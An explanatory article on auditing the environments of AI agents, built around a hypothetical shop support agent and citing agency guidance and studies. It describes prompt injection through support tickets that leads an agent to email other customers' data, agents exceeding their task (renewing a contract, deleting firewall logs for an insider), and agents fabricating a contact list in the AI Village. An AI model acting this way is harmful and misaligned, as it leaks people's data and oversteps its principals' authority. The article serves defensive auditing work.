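# Periodic hazard audits of the environments in which AI agents act

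## What is a hazard audit of an AI agent's environment?

A hazard audit of an AI agent's environment is a survey of everything the agent can reach, done to find what could go wrong. The auditors list dangerous conditions, judge how serious each one is, check the safeguards against it and record what they could not examine. They repeat the work as the environment changes. They examine the agent's surroundings rather than the language model inside it, because a well-behaved model can still do damage if it is given the wrong account or the wrong data. The practice is new, but most of its method is older than AI agents and comes from engineers in chemical plants and workshops and from security staff's reviews of who may log in to which systems.

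### A support agent and its surroundings

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call. For example, a shop might run a customer support agent with three tools: a ticket reader, a database query and an email sender. When a ticket comes in, the agent reads it, looks up the order in the database and emails a reply.

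An agent's operational environment includes everything the agent can read or change and everything that can influence the agent. This covers the accounts its tools log in with, the data those tools can access, the network, other agents, and the staff who take over cases from the agent.

Permissions determine what the agent may do with all this. The shop gave its agent permission to look up orders, but the developer who built the database tool reused an account from the reporting team, and that account can also change and delete records. An agent's effective permissions cover everything it can actually do, including through inherited accounts and other systems. Here they are much broader than the shop intended.

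The reused account is a hazard, which is a condition of the environment that can lead to harm but may never do so. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The same account therefore carries a small risk if the shop can restore deleted orders from last night's backup and a larger one if it keeps no backups.

Another hazard is harder to spot because it comes from a combination of tools. Anyone can write a ticket, so a ticket can carry a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction. The database holds every customer's address, and the email tool will send to any recipient. A stranger can therefore use a ticket to ask for other people's data and receive it by email, with every tool working as its developer intended.

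A mitigation is a measure that makes a hazard less likely to cause harm or makes the harm smaller. The shop could replace the reused account with a read-only one, or let the agent write only to the address on the customer's own record. It could also have an employee approve any email that contains personal data. This approval step is a barrier, a mitigation meant to stop a harmful action in progress.

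An audit will have blind spots, which are parts of the environment, or kinds of hazard, that it did not or could not examine. For example, the ticket system might be hosted by an outside company that will not disclose which of its staff can edit tickets. If the auditors leave a blind spot out of their report, readers cannot tell it from something the auditors checked and found safe.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies issued jointly in 2026, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and fetches account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions,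 the attacker can call sensitive account functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack depends on the inadequate review, the overly broad access and the poor separation, not on a misbehaving model. Auditors could have found all three problems before the attack.

### How it differs from evaluation, monitoring, penetration testing and certification

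Most organisations that run agents already check them in some way, and people can easily mistake one of those checks for a hazard audit.

Evaluating the model means giving it test tasks and scoring what it does. For the support agent, an evaluator might write two hundred tickets, hide instructions in some of them, and count how often the model obeys. The score helps estimate how likely the email hazard is to cause harm. But evaluators who run the model in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems) with a stand-in database will learn nothing about the reused account. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that evaluations of agents only partly capture real deployment conditions, and that small changes in wording can alter the results.

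Live monitoring tracks a running agent's tool calls, outputs and privilege changes. Because it covers what the agent does, it misses hazards that have not yet led to an action. The support agent's account could go a year with an unused permission to delete records and no log entry to show it. Monitoring can also miss some actions. Tools may do part of their work outside the monitored boundary, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, and an attacker who acts through an agent's trusted identity leaves logs that look legitimate.

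Penetration testing comes closer. The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to get round a system's security features. They often combine several weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would give. A good tester would probably find the route from ticket to database to email. But the tester acts as an attacker, and an agent can do harm without being attacked. The support agent might misread an angry complaint as a request to close the account, and delete the record of a customer who is still owed a refund. A test report also lists the attacks that worked instead of giving an inventory of the environment.

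Compliance certification checks an organisation against a fixed list of requirements, such as a written access policy and proof that staff follow it. Unlike a hazard audit, it gives outsiders a common measure. But requirements written for every company cannot cover the particular way this shop's three tools combine. The shop could meet all of them and still leave the route for a stranger's ticket open.

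Auditors use evaluation scores to help estimate likelihood, monitoring logs to find near misses, and penetration tests to check whether a barrier holds.

### The audit cycle

The work runs through eight steps, and for the support agent they look like this.

1. Define the scope. The auditors write down which agents, which systems and which kinds of harm they will examine. If the shop's billing agent reads notes that the support agent leaves on an order, the billing agent belongs in the scope as well.
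2. Find the agents. The shop's own list may be out of date, so the auditors compare it with what is running. Someone in sales may have connected a trial agent to the same mailbox in March and forgotten it.
3. Map their access. For each agent the auditors trace the tools, the accounts behind the tools and the data behind the accounts, until they know the effective permissions. The reporting team's account turns up here.
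4. Identify hazards. They go through the tools singly and in combination and work out what could go wrong, with an attacker and without one.
5. Rate the hazards by likelihood and severity, so that the shop can start with the worst. For a system with little history this is largely judgement.
6. Choose mitigations and test them. The shop switches to a read-only account, and somebody then tries to delete a test record through the agent's database tool. Until they have tried, all they know is that a setting says "read-only".
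7. Record the result in a hazard log, the running record of hazards, blind spots, mitigations, owners and dates that the auditors carry from one audit to the next.
8. Audit again. Developers add tools, suppliers change their products and staff move on. The gradual difference between the environment that the auditors saw and the one that now exists is called drift.

Auditors may have to return to step four after a mitigation, because it changes the environment and can introduce a new hazard. For example, an employee who has to approve emails becomes part of the environment, and may stop reading them if there are three hundred a day.

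### Chemical plants, workshops and access reviews

In the United States, the industrial form of this method became a legal requirement because of a series of disasters. A release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then investigated American producers and users of the same chemical. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) reports that the agency found existing standards focused on routine, daily exposure and did not cover the precautions needed to prevent a large accidental release. In August 1985, another release injured 135 people at Institute, West Virginia.

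OSHA then ran a programme of special inspections and concluded that inspectors had to examine a plant's management systems as well as its physical condition. The programme's final report also warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology", and recommended standards for how a company manages its hazards overall. OSHA proposed such a rule in July 1990. Four months later, Congress required one in the Clean Air Act Amendments, and OSHA issued the final rule in February 1992.

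Process hazard analysis is the part of the rule that matters most here. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), currently requires employers to identify, evaluate and control the hazards of each covered process. Employers first compile written information about the chemicals, technology and equipment. A team then analyzes the process using a suitable method, such as a what-if review, a checklist or a hazard and operability study. At least one member must have experience of that particular process, and one must know the method. The team must consider earlier incidents, human factors and the consequences if controls fail. The employer must then resolve the recommendations, document how, and keep the records for as long as the process exists. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

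Much of this applies to agents with little change. Compiling the process information first corresponds to mapping an agent's access before looking for hazards. The eCFR text counts interconnected vessels as a single process, and it is sensible to scope agents that pass work to one another the same way. The text also requires employers to consider how most changes will affect safety before making them, without waiting for the next scheduled analysis. Despite its name, the hazard audit of an agent's environment derives from process hazard analysis, which OSHA listed separately from "compliance safety audits" when it drafted the rule.

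Job hazard analysis does similar work for a single task. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that OSHA encourages it but does not specifically require it. In OSHA's *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002), a booklet for employers and supervisors, the analyst watches a worker do the job and lists each step. The analyst then asks what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, how it could arise, what else would contribute and how likely it is. In one example, a metalworker is clearing a snag when a rotating pulley catches his hand and severs his fingers. OSHA rates the likelihood as high because the pulley has no guard and the machine is running while he works. It expects training to help little, since people cannot react fast enough, and prefers controls that physically change the machine or the workplace.

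An auditor can describe the support agent's email hazard in the same form. The setting is the ticket queue, the trigger is a stranger's ticket containing an instruction, the exposed parties are all the customers in the database, and the consequence is that their addresses leave the company. An email tool with no limit on recipients is a contributing factor. Speed matters here too, because the agent can send the message before anyone has opened a log, so a limit inside the email tool protects customers better than asking staff to watch for problems. OSHA also tells analysts to make clear to the worker that they are evaluating the job and not the worker's performance, much as hazard auditors distinguish the environment from the model. It recommends periodic review even if the job has not changed, because a later review may find hazards the analyst missed.

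The access review comes from information security. Someone goes through the list of accounts and privileges, checks whether each is still necessary, and removes those that are not. The review is based on the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent (or, traditionally, an employee) only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains both the rule and the review. It extends least privilege to "processes acting on behalf of users", which on a plain reading covers AI agents. It lets each organisation decide how often to review privileges, so one that chooses to do so once a year complies even if its developers give the agent a new tool every week.

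NIST also warns that software with higher privileges than the person using it can indirectly give that person more access than they were assigned. For example, the customer who writes a ticket has no database account but reaches the database through the support agent, which has one.

The access review provides an inventory and a routine for removing access, but it doesn't identify the hazards. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the support agent needs to read tickets, query customers and send email, yet leave the combination as dangerous as before. To find the combination, auditors need the questions people learned to ask in the chemical plant and the metal shop. OSHA and NIST wrote for factories and conventional computer systems, and the method's long use there is a reason to try it on agents but doesn't prove that it reduces the harm they do.

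### Is there a standard?

There appeared to be no agreed standard for this audit by the spring of 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the immaturity of relevant standards as one factor that makes the risks of agents worse. NIST had by then started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US federal government, reported that research and guidance would follow "in the coming months". NIST was collecting views on security threats, safeguards and assessment methods until 9 March, and on agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury described the result as an "emerging framework".

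OWASP, a community that catalogues software weaknesses, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, and the Australian Signals Directorate refers its readers to it. Such a list helps with step four of the cycle, but it does not cover how to find the agents or what to record. Anyone who commissions an audit should check whether NIST, OWASP, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published something newer. Without a common standard, two teams auditing the same agent can differ on the scope, the rating scale and what counts as a finding, so an organisation that wants to compare this year's audit with last year's has to use the same method each time.

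## How do digital hazards differ from physical ones?

Process hazard analysis and job hazard analysis come from workplaces that an inspector can walk around. An agent's environment consists mostly of accounts, software and data, so an auditor using these methods there has to allow for six differences: whether people can see a hazard, how fast harm spreads, whether distance offers protection, whether anyone can undo the damage, whether the environment changes without notice, and whether something in it may be hostile.

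### Six points of comparison

Anyone who walked past the metalworker's machine in OSHA's example could see that the pulley had no guard. But running queries through the support agent's reused account doesn't reveal whether it can also delete records, because the queries work the same way in either case. To find out, an auditor has to check the database's permission settings, which requires knowing that the account exists and having the right to inspect it.

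Digital harm can be both fast and widespread, whereas the pulley moves too fast for people to react but injures one person at a time. An employee who wrongly deletes 10,000 customer records by hand, at one every twenty seconds, needs about seven working days, and a colleague will probably notice on the first day. An agent can delete them all in seconds with one command through its database tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can run faster than people can monitor them, so that errors and malicious acts go unnoticed.

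Distance protects people from physical hazards. A plant can put its storage tanks a kilometre from the nearest houses, and a leaking gas thins out on the way. A bad command, however, has the same effect whether the server is in the next room or on another continent. Two systems are separated only if no connection joins them, or if no account works on both. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating high-risk agents into distinct domains, which is the nearest digital equivalent of physical distance, but one forgotten shared password can undo that separation.

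Some digital damage is easier to reverse than any injury. The shop can restore deleted orders exactly as they were if it has a recent backup that the agent's account couldn't delete, but it can't take back an email the agent has sent. The same database tool can therefore cause recoverable damage when the agent deletes a record and permanent damage when it discloses one. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood, which means rating actions separately even when they go through the same tool.

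A supplier can change an agent's tool between two calls, whereas adding a pipe to a chemical plant takes a purchase order, a welder and several days, and people notice. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server supplies each tool's name and description, and the model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that the programs hosting agents fetch updated descriptions without validating them, and that automatic updates make this worse. A tool's instructions can therefore change the day after an auditor approves it, even if nobody at the organization using the agent has changed anything.

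Finally, some of the text in an agent's environment may come from a person who wants the agent to do harm. Plants face sabotage too, but process hazard analysis developed around equipment that wears out and people who make mistakes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes attackers who act only through material that a model will later read, such as web pages, emails, support tickets and code repositories. The survey also notes that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

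Attackers also make a hazard's likelihood harder to estimate. If a plant maintains its valves, one that has stuck about once in ten years will probably keep sticking at about that rate. A route for injecting instructions into an agent may go unused for years, then attract attackers every day once somebody publishes it. An auditor who works only from past frequency will underestimate the likelihood of such an attack.

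### How data leaks

Suppose a stranger uses a ticket to persuade the support agent to reveal another customer's address. The agent retrieves a copy from the database, and the original record stays in place. A stock count can reveal a warehouse theft because goods are missing, but a check for missing records would not reveal this one.

The agent then writes the address into a reply, which goes out through the usual email tool in the same format as the hundreds of legitimate replies the shop sends that day. A security system that looks for large file transfers or connections to strange servers would not flag it.

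Once the reply reaches a mailbox outside the shop's control, the recipient can copy, forward or sell it. The shop can ask the recipient to delete it but cannot check that they did. The shop could make a leaked password useless by changing it, but a customer cannot change her date of birth.

An agent can leak private information without any attacker. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, counts sending even accurate data as a violation if it goes to the wrong recipient, for the wrong purpose or without the person's consent. An agent that arranges meetings can leak a diagnosis by explaining why someone is busy. One cause is how developers train the models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, that most models learn to deal with a single user and have no reliable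 way to track which information belongs to whom. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

Where several agents work together, sensitive data can also spread between them without appearing in the final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that sent a patient a correct appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which only had to verify something. The study ran five models on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a set of sensitive fields and a list of those the task needed. Across the 4,979 runs examined, unnecessary sensitive data appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, while messages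 between agents contained it in 68.8% of runs. In 41.7% of runs, such data appeared in a message or the agents' shared memory but not in the final output, so someone who read only that output would have missed it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count a field as leaked when one agent needlessly passes it to another, even if both belong to the same hospital and no outsider sees it, so the 68.8% measures exposure more than harm. They also tested older models, such as GPT-4o. But copies left in messages and memory may end up in logs, which more people and programs can read. Splitting the work among agents reduced leakage in the final output, which was 43.2% with a single agent, but raised total exposure to 68.9%, so an auditor who checked only the final output would have recorded an improvement.

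### Why safe tools can be dangerous together

Each of the support agent's three tools is harmless alone, but together they give a stranger a way to reach the customer records. Machines in a workshop mostly stay in place, and parts move between them in a planned order. An agent chooses the order in which it uses its tools, and it can pass anything it has read to any of them.

The number of tool combinations grows quickly. Three tools make three pairs, while twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of 12,230 tools available through MCP servers, found that most of the risky ones cover only one stage of an attack. An attacker therefore needs tools that complement one another, and can find them on one server or across several.

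Combining data from several tools can also reveal something that no single tool contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contact list identifies the other guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history contains a query about non-compete clauses. The agent infers that the employee may be looking for a new job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager. No one attacked the system, and every tool returned correct data that the employee had allowed it to read.

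Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases on this pattern. In each, the model saw descriptions of six tools, chose some, received prepared records from those it chose and wrote an answer. No single record supported the sensitive conclusion, and the task didn't require that conclusion. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Without warnings in the instructions, they scored 20.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines completion with non-disclosure. Three kinds of warning raised that score by only about 3.4 points.

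Qiao and colleagues constructed each synthetic case so that the fragments would fit together, so the 88.6% figure does not estimate how often agents leak this way at work. It is still evidence against relying on the model to notice the problem, or on a review that checks only whether each data source is acceptable.

### How errors cascade

A cascade is a chain in which one action or error triggers others across tools, agents or systems. Four features of an agent's environment make cascades more likely, and the shop could easily have all four.

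Shared accounts connect otherwise unrelated agents. If a support agent and a billing agent log in with the same key, a thief who takes it from one can act as both. Canceling the key to stop the thief will also stop both agents.

Agents may also trust each other's outputs. The billing agent might read "refund approved" in an order note and pay, without checking whether an employee approved anything. Reid and colleagues name free-form text as a risk factor because it gives an agent many ways to express an error that looks valid. They recommend fixed forms that the receiving agent can check for completeness. This check will catch a missing refund amount but may miss a wrong one.

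Automatic triggers spread an error without anyone making another decision. Mistakenly marking an order as returned might start a refund, change the stock count and send the customer a message. Retries also multiply errors. If a payment service pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude the payment failed and try again. If the agent, its tool and the payment software each make up to three attempts, one request can become 27.

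The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical failure that combines several of these. One agent plans, a second retrieves information and a third carries out actions, and they delegate work to each other without strong checks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and hand over unclear subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented outputs that other agents accept as true. An agent then selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which returns harmful instructions that compromise another agent. The compromised agent spreads false information and exposes sensitive documents. An auditor who examined each agent separately could have missed the danger, because it came from how closely the agents depended on each other.

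Experimental results on how readily errors spread are more mixed. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a debate, a vote and a hierarchy, on questions whose answers required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each arrangement was run with three Qwen models. Inserting a factual error into one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while inserting it into the input that the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. In one case, the accuracy of a mesh of agents dropped from 38% to 8%.

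The difference matters for audits because agents can correct another agent's mistake only if they have better information. A wrong entry in a customer database that every agent reads is therefore likely to do more damage than the same error in one agent's message. Yu and colleagues also switched off one agent's function and tried to identify the agent responsible. They succeeded 43% of the time when they judged by how much each agent's own behaviour had changed, and 77% of the time when they also accounted for errors from upstream, because the agent with the most obvious symptoms is often downstream of the fault.

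Other results show agents removing errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. Jamshidi and colleagues split the answers into individual claims and scored them for unsupported content from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Claims became worse in only 7.3% of the steps from one agent to the next. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or "corrected" true claims.

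This is evidence against the idea that errors always grow as they pass from agent to agent, though it's weaker than it looks. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same averages for each model as for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from which model went last. Every agent could also see the original question, whereas a billing agent may see only the note that the support agent left. Finally, both experiments measured answers to questions, which an agent can correct by rewriting the text. It would have to recover the money to correct a mistaken refund.

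Reid and colleagues describe how an error spread among agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies did not by itself prevent the error from spreading.

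### Do the barriers fail independently?

Organisations usually respond to such risks by adding barriers, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends several overlapping layers. How much protection several barriers give depends on whether they fail independently. In the 1990s, chemical engineers developed a way to estimate this, called layers of protection analysis. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, and estimates how often the cause occurs and how often each barrier between them fails when needed. The analyst gives a barrier full credit only if it works independently of the others and can be tested.

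Take a wrong bulk deletion by the support agent, with invented numbers. The agent attempts one twice a year. Three barriers stand in the way: a second language model that reviews the command, an employee who must approve it, and a limit in the database tool on how many records one command can delete. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the expected number of harmful deletions is

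2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year,

or one in 500 years. Now suppose that the employee reads only the reviewing model's summary and approves whatever it recommends. Those two barriers always fail together and count as one:

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year,

or one in 50 years. The shop still has three barriers on paper, but the risk is ten times higher. Most real cases fall somewhere between. If the employee misses half of the bad commands that the reviewing model misses, the figure is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. The number to look for is how often the second barrier fails *when the first has already failed*, and testing each barrier alone won't reveal it.

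Barriers that share a model are unlikely to be fully independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure can't be used directly in the calculation, because it covers only cases where both models have already failed, but it shows that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adds human approval when the stakes are high. If the agents are copies of one model, their combined approval may provide little more assurance than approval from one of them.

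A shared account can defeat barriers that look unrelated. If the support agent's account can also change the tool's settings, the agent can raise the deletion limit, and if it can write to the backup, the shop may lose its means of recovery in the same incident. A shared network is another common cause of failure, since an outage could cut off both the reviewing model and the employee's approval screen. The tool will still fail safely if it refuses to delete without an approval, but if it proceeds after a minute without a response, the outage removes both barriers at once.

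The assumption that defences fail independently holds even less well against an attacker, who can look for one input that gets past all of them. An attacker might write a ticket that persuades the agent a deletion is routine, and the agent's explanation might then persuade both the reviewing model and the employee. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude from their survey that separate defences rarely combine well.

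Retries raise the first number in the calculation. If the agent rewords a refused command and submits it four more times, two attempted wrong deletions a year become as many as ten. Even if the barriers fail independently of each other and each attempt is independent of the last, the expected number of wrong deletions rises from 0.002 to about 0.01 a year. Plant engineers can often take failure rates from years of tests and maintenance records. The shop has no such history for its reviewing model, and the supplier may replace the model next month. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how many deletions will occur.

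### Where the contrast is overdrawn

Physical hazards can be hidden. Carbon monoxide has no smell, pipes corrode under their insulation, and a stuck relief valve can go unnoticed for years until the pressure rises. Failures in plants can also cascade, as when a fire under one tank heats a neighbouring tank until it bursts too. Chemical engineers invented layers of protection analysis for equipment whose safeguards could fail together.

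Digital systems have some advantages over physical plants. The shop can copy its database and let the agent delete everything in the copy a thousand times, whereas a plant can't repeatedly destroy a reactor to test it. A log can also record every tool call to the millisecond. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents' logs are often fragmented, repetitive and very large, so an exact record may still not explain what went wrong. But if the shop has good logs and tested backups, it may understand and repair a wrong deletion better than a plant could repair the damage from a fire.

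A digital hazard can also be a physical one when an agent controls equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where a wrong command can have physical consequences.

Engineers already have a hybrid method for industrial control systems, called cyber process hazard analysis. It brings together people from operations, engineering, information technology and health and safety, because none of them knows the whole system. They start from network diagrams, known software weaknesses and earlier hazard analyses. They divide the system into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). For each zone and conduit, they ask how an attack or failure could cause physical harm, list the existing safeguards and rate the risk on the scale the company uses for its other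 hazards.

The method predates language-model agents and has not been proven on them, but a dairy whose agent schedules the cooling of its milk tanks could still start with it. The cooling controllers would form one zone, and the agent's scheduling tool would be a conduit into it. A false instruction in a supplier's delivery note might lead the agent to set the temperature too high and spoil the milk. A software limit on the temperature would help unless the agent's account could change it. A mechanical thermostat that switches the cooling back on at six degrees would share no model, account or network with the agent.

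## How do auditors establish what each agent can reach?

The estimate for the shop's three barriers assumed that somebody knew which account each barrier used. Auditors usually have to find the agents first and then work out for themselves which accounts are used.

### Finding the agents

The shop's list of approved agents will probably be incomplete, because an employee can often connect an agent to her mailbox in a few minutes without asking anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The directorate doesn't explain how to find the running agents, but auditors can adapt older methods for finding software that staff have installed without approval. Those methods involve checking several places, because no single place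 shows everything.

An identity provider is the service staff use to log in to the company's other systems. Its logs list which applications requested a login, for whom and when, so auditors can notice an employee's account that signs in at three every morning and ask whether an agent is using it. The logs don't show an agent that uses a key saved in a file, because it never goes through the login page.

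When someone clicks "allow" to let an outside application use their account, they create a connected-application grant. A mail system's administrator can usually list these grants and the access each one gives. For example, the list would include a trial agent that someone in sales connected in March, which may still have access even though everyone has forgotten it.

Network traffic shows connections to the companies that sell access to language models. These connections can reveal a script on a warehouse computer that nobody mentioned, but encryption hides their content, so an agent looks much like an employee using a chatbot. An agent that a supplier has switched on inside software the shop already uses won't stand out either, because the traffic goes to the same supplier as before.

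Expense records show subscriptions that a department paid for itself, but not free trials. Interviews reveal some of the rest. Asking people which tasks they no longer do by hand works better than asking whether they use an AI agent, since many will call it an automation or an assistant. Interviewees also need to know that they won't get into trouble. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, and a punitive search could do the same.

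Suppose the registry lists twelve agents and the search finds fourteen, including ten of those twelve. The other four are running without approval, and each needs either an owner or a shutdown date. The two registered agents that the search didn't find also matter, because their accounts and keys may still work. Denying access to everything outside the registry would make the search less urgent, but it could miss an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the agent would look like the employee.

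The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents also create others to handle part of a task. These new agents may exist for only a few minutes, so listing each one would be impractical, but the registry can record which agents can create others and what access they can pass on.

### What the inventory records

Suppose the shop has taken the earlier advice and given its database tool a read-only account. It has also given the support agent a fourth tool, a report runner that saves weekly figures on returns. The auditors ask the agent's owner to fill in an inventory entry.

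| Field | The owner's answer | What the auditors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Knowing who decides what access the agent needs |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders and report on returns | Spotting access that the purpose doesn't require |
| Model | Supplier, name and version | Checking whether earlier test results still apply |
| Tools | Ticket reader, customer database, email sender, report runner | Starting points for the map |
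| Accounts used | One for each tool; the report runner uses the reporting team's | Tracing effective permissions |
| Data read | Tickets, names, addresses, orders, sales figures | Finding what could leak |
| Systems changed | Outgoing email, report files | Finding what could break |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall an email; staff can delete a report | Rating severity |
| Who can switch it off | The engineer on call | Limiting the harm once something has gone wrong |

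OpenAI recommends a similar but shorter entry that lists the agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. It recommends this for pilots as well as agents in full use, which makes sense because a pilot can run on real accounts.

The last row needs a second name because, as OpenAI points out, stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a login token valid at another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The engineer on call can stop the support agent, but perhaps only the database administrator can cancel its keys. If a supplier runs the agent, the supplier may control one of these operations.

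The table records what the owner believes. Its entry for "systems changed" is wrong, and the auditors will discover this only when they trace the report runner's account.

### Granted, effective and used permissions

Granted permissions are what somebody formally approved, effective permissions are what the agent can actually do, and used permissions are what it has done over some period, according to the logs. The shop granted the report runner the right to read sales figures and save a report. Over the past ninety days it has done only that, thirteen times. But its account belongs to the Reporting group, which belongs to the larger Finance group, whose members can write to the billing system. An auditor who read only the account's own settings would not see this access. The Australian Signals Directorate lists such unintended inheritance among the ways an agent ends up with more access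 than its function needs.

The auditors compare the agent's granted, effective and used permissions. If the effective permissions go beyond the granted ones, as with billing, the agent has access that nobody decided to give it. If they go beyond the used ones, the auditors can consider removing the unused permissions. If the logs show the agent doing something outside its granted permissions, the auditors should treat it as a possible incident and find out what happened before they change the settings.

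An unused permission may still be necessary, since a tool that prepares the annual stock count will look idle for eleven months. A permission the agent never uses can also look used if the logs record the account but not the program using it, because the reporting team's own work in billing will appear under the same account.

Effective permissions can also grow when a supplier updates a tool. OpenAI recommends blocking any newly exposed actions until the owner has reviewed them.

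### Whose rights does the agent use?

An agent can act with the rights of the person it works for or log in with its own account. Each arrangement causes different problems.

If an agent inherits the user's rights, it can reach everything the user can, however small the task. A finance director who asks an assistant to tidy her calendar may also have given it access to payroll records. The agent's effective permissions therefore vary by user, so auditors who test it with a junior employee's login will underestimate what a prompt injection could do in the director's session.

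An agent with its own account has the same rights no matter who is asking. Developers often choose this setup because it is simple, and several agents may end up sharing one such service account. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person making the request. A user with few rights can then get an agent with many to act for them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider has that permission too.

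The remedy is to check the user's rights as well as the agent's, and preferably the task too. If *U* is what the user may do, *A* what the agent may do and *T* what the current task requires, the agent should be able to do only what belongs to all three:

*allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T*

A customer who asks about her parcel may see her own orders (*U*). The support agent can read every order (*A*), and the ticket concerns order 4417 (*T*), so the agent should be able to read only order 4417. An ordinary service account enforces only *A*. Enforcing *U* requires passing the customer's verified identity to the database. OpenAI describes enforcing *T* with a token issued for each task, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action.

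An action can fall outside an agent's task even when the user and the agent both have the rights to take it. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an agent that pays invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may try to renew it because the supplier and the amount are both within its limits. But nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract, and a list of permitted payments would not show an auditor that the renewal falls outside the task.

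### Drawing the map and searching it

Auditors can now draw the support agent's environment as a graph. Each point is a person, a tool, a system or the agent itself. An arrow from one point to another means that information or a command can pass that way and have an effect. The shop's graph has ten arrows.

| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Ticket reader | Anyone can write a ticket |
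| Ticket reader | Agent | The agent reads the text |
| Customer database | Agent | The agent can look up any customer |
| Agent | Email sender | The agent chooses the recipient and the wording |
| Email sender | Any mailbox | The tool doesn't restrict recipients |
| Agent | Report runner | The agent chooses what goes into a report |
| Report runner | Billing | Its account inherits write access from Finance |
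| Report runner | Storage | It saves reports there |
| Storage | Refund job | A new file starts the job |
| Refund job | Customers' cards | The job pays whatever the file lists |

No arrow runs from the agent to the customer database because the agent's account there is read-only. The refund job is a small program that the finance team wrote years ago. Staff used to put lists of approved refunds into storage, and the job still pays the refunds on any list it finds there.

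To find out what a stranger can affect, the auditors start at the stranger's point on the diagram and follow every arrow leading out of it. They repeat this from each new point until they find no more.

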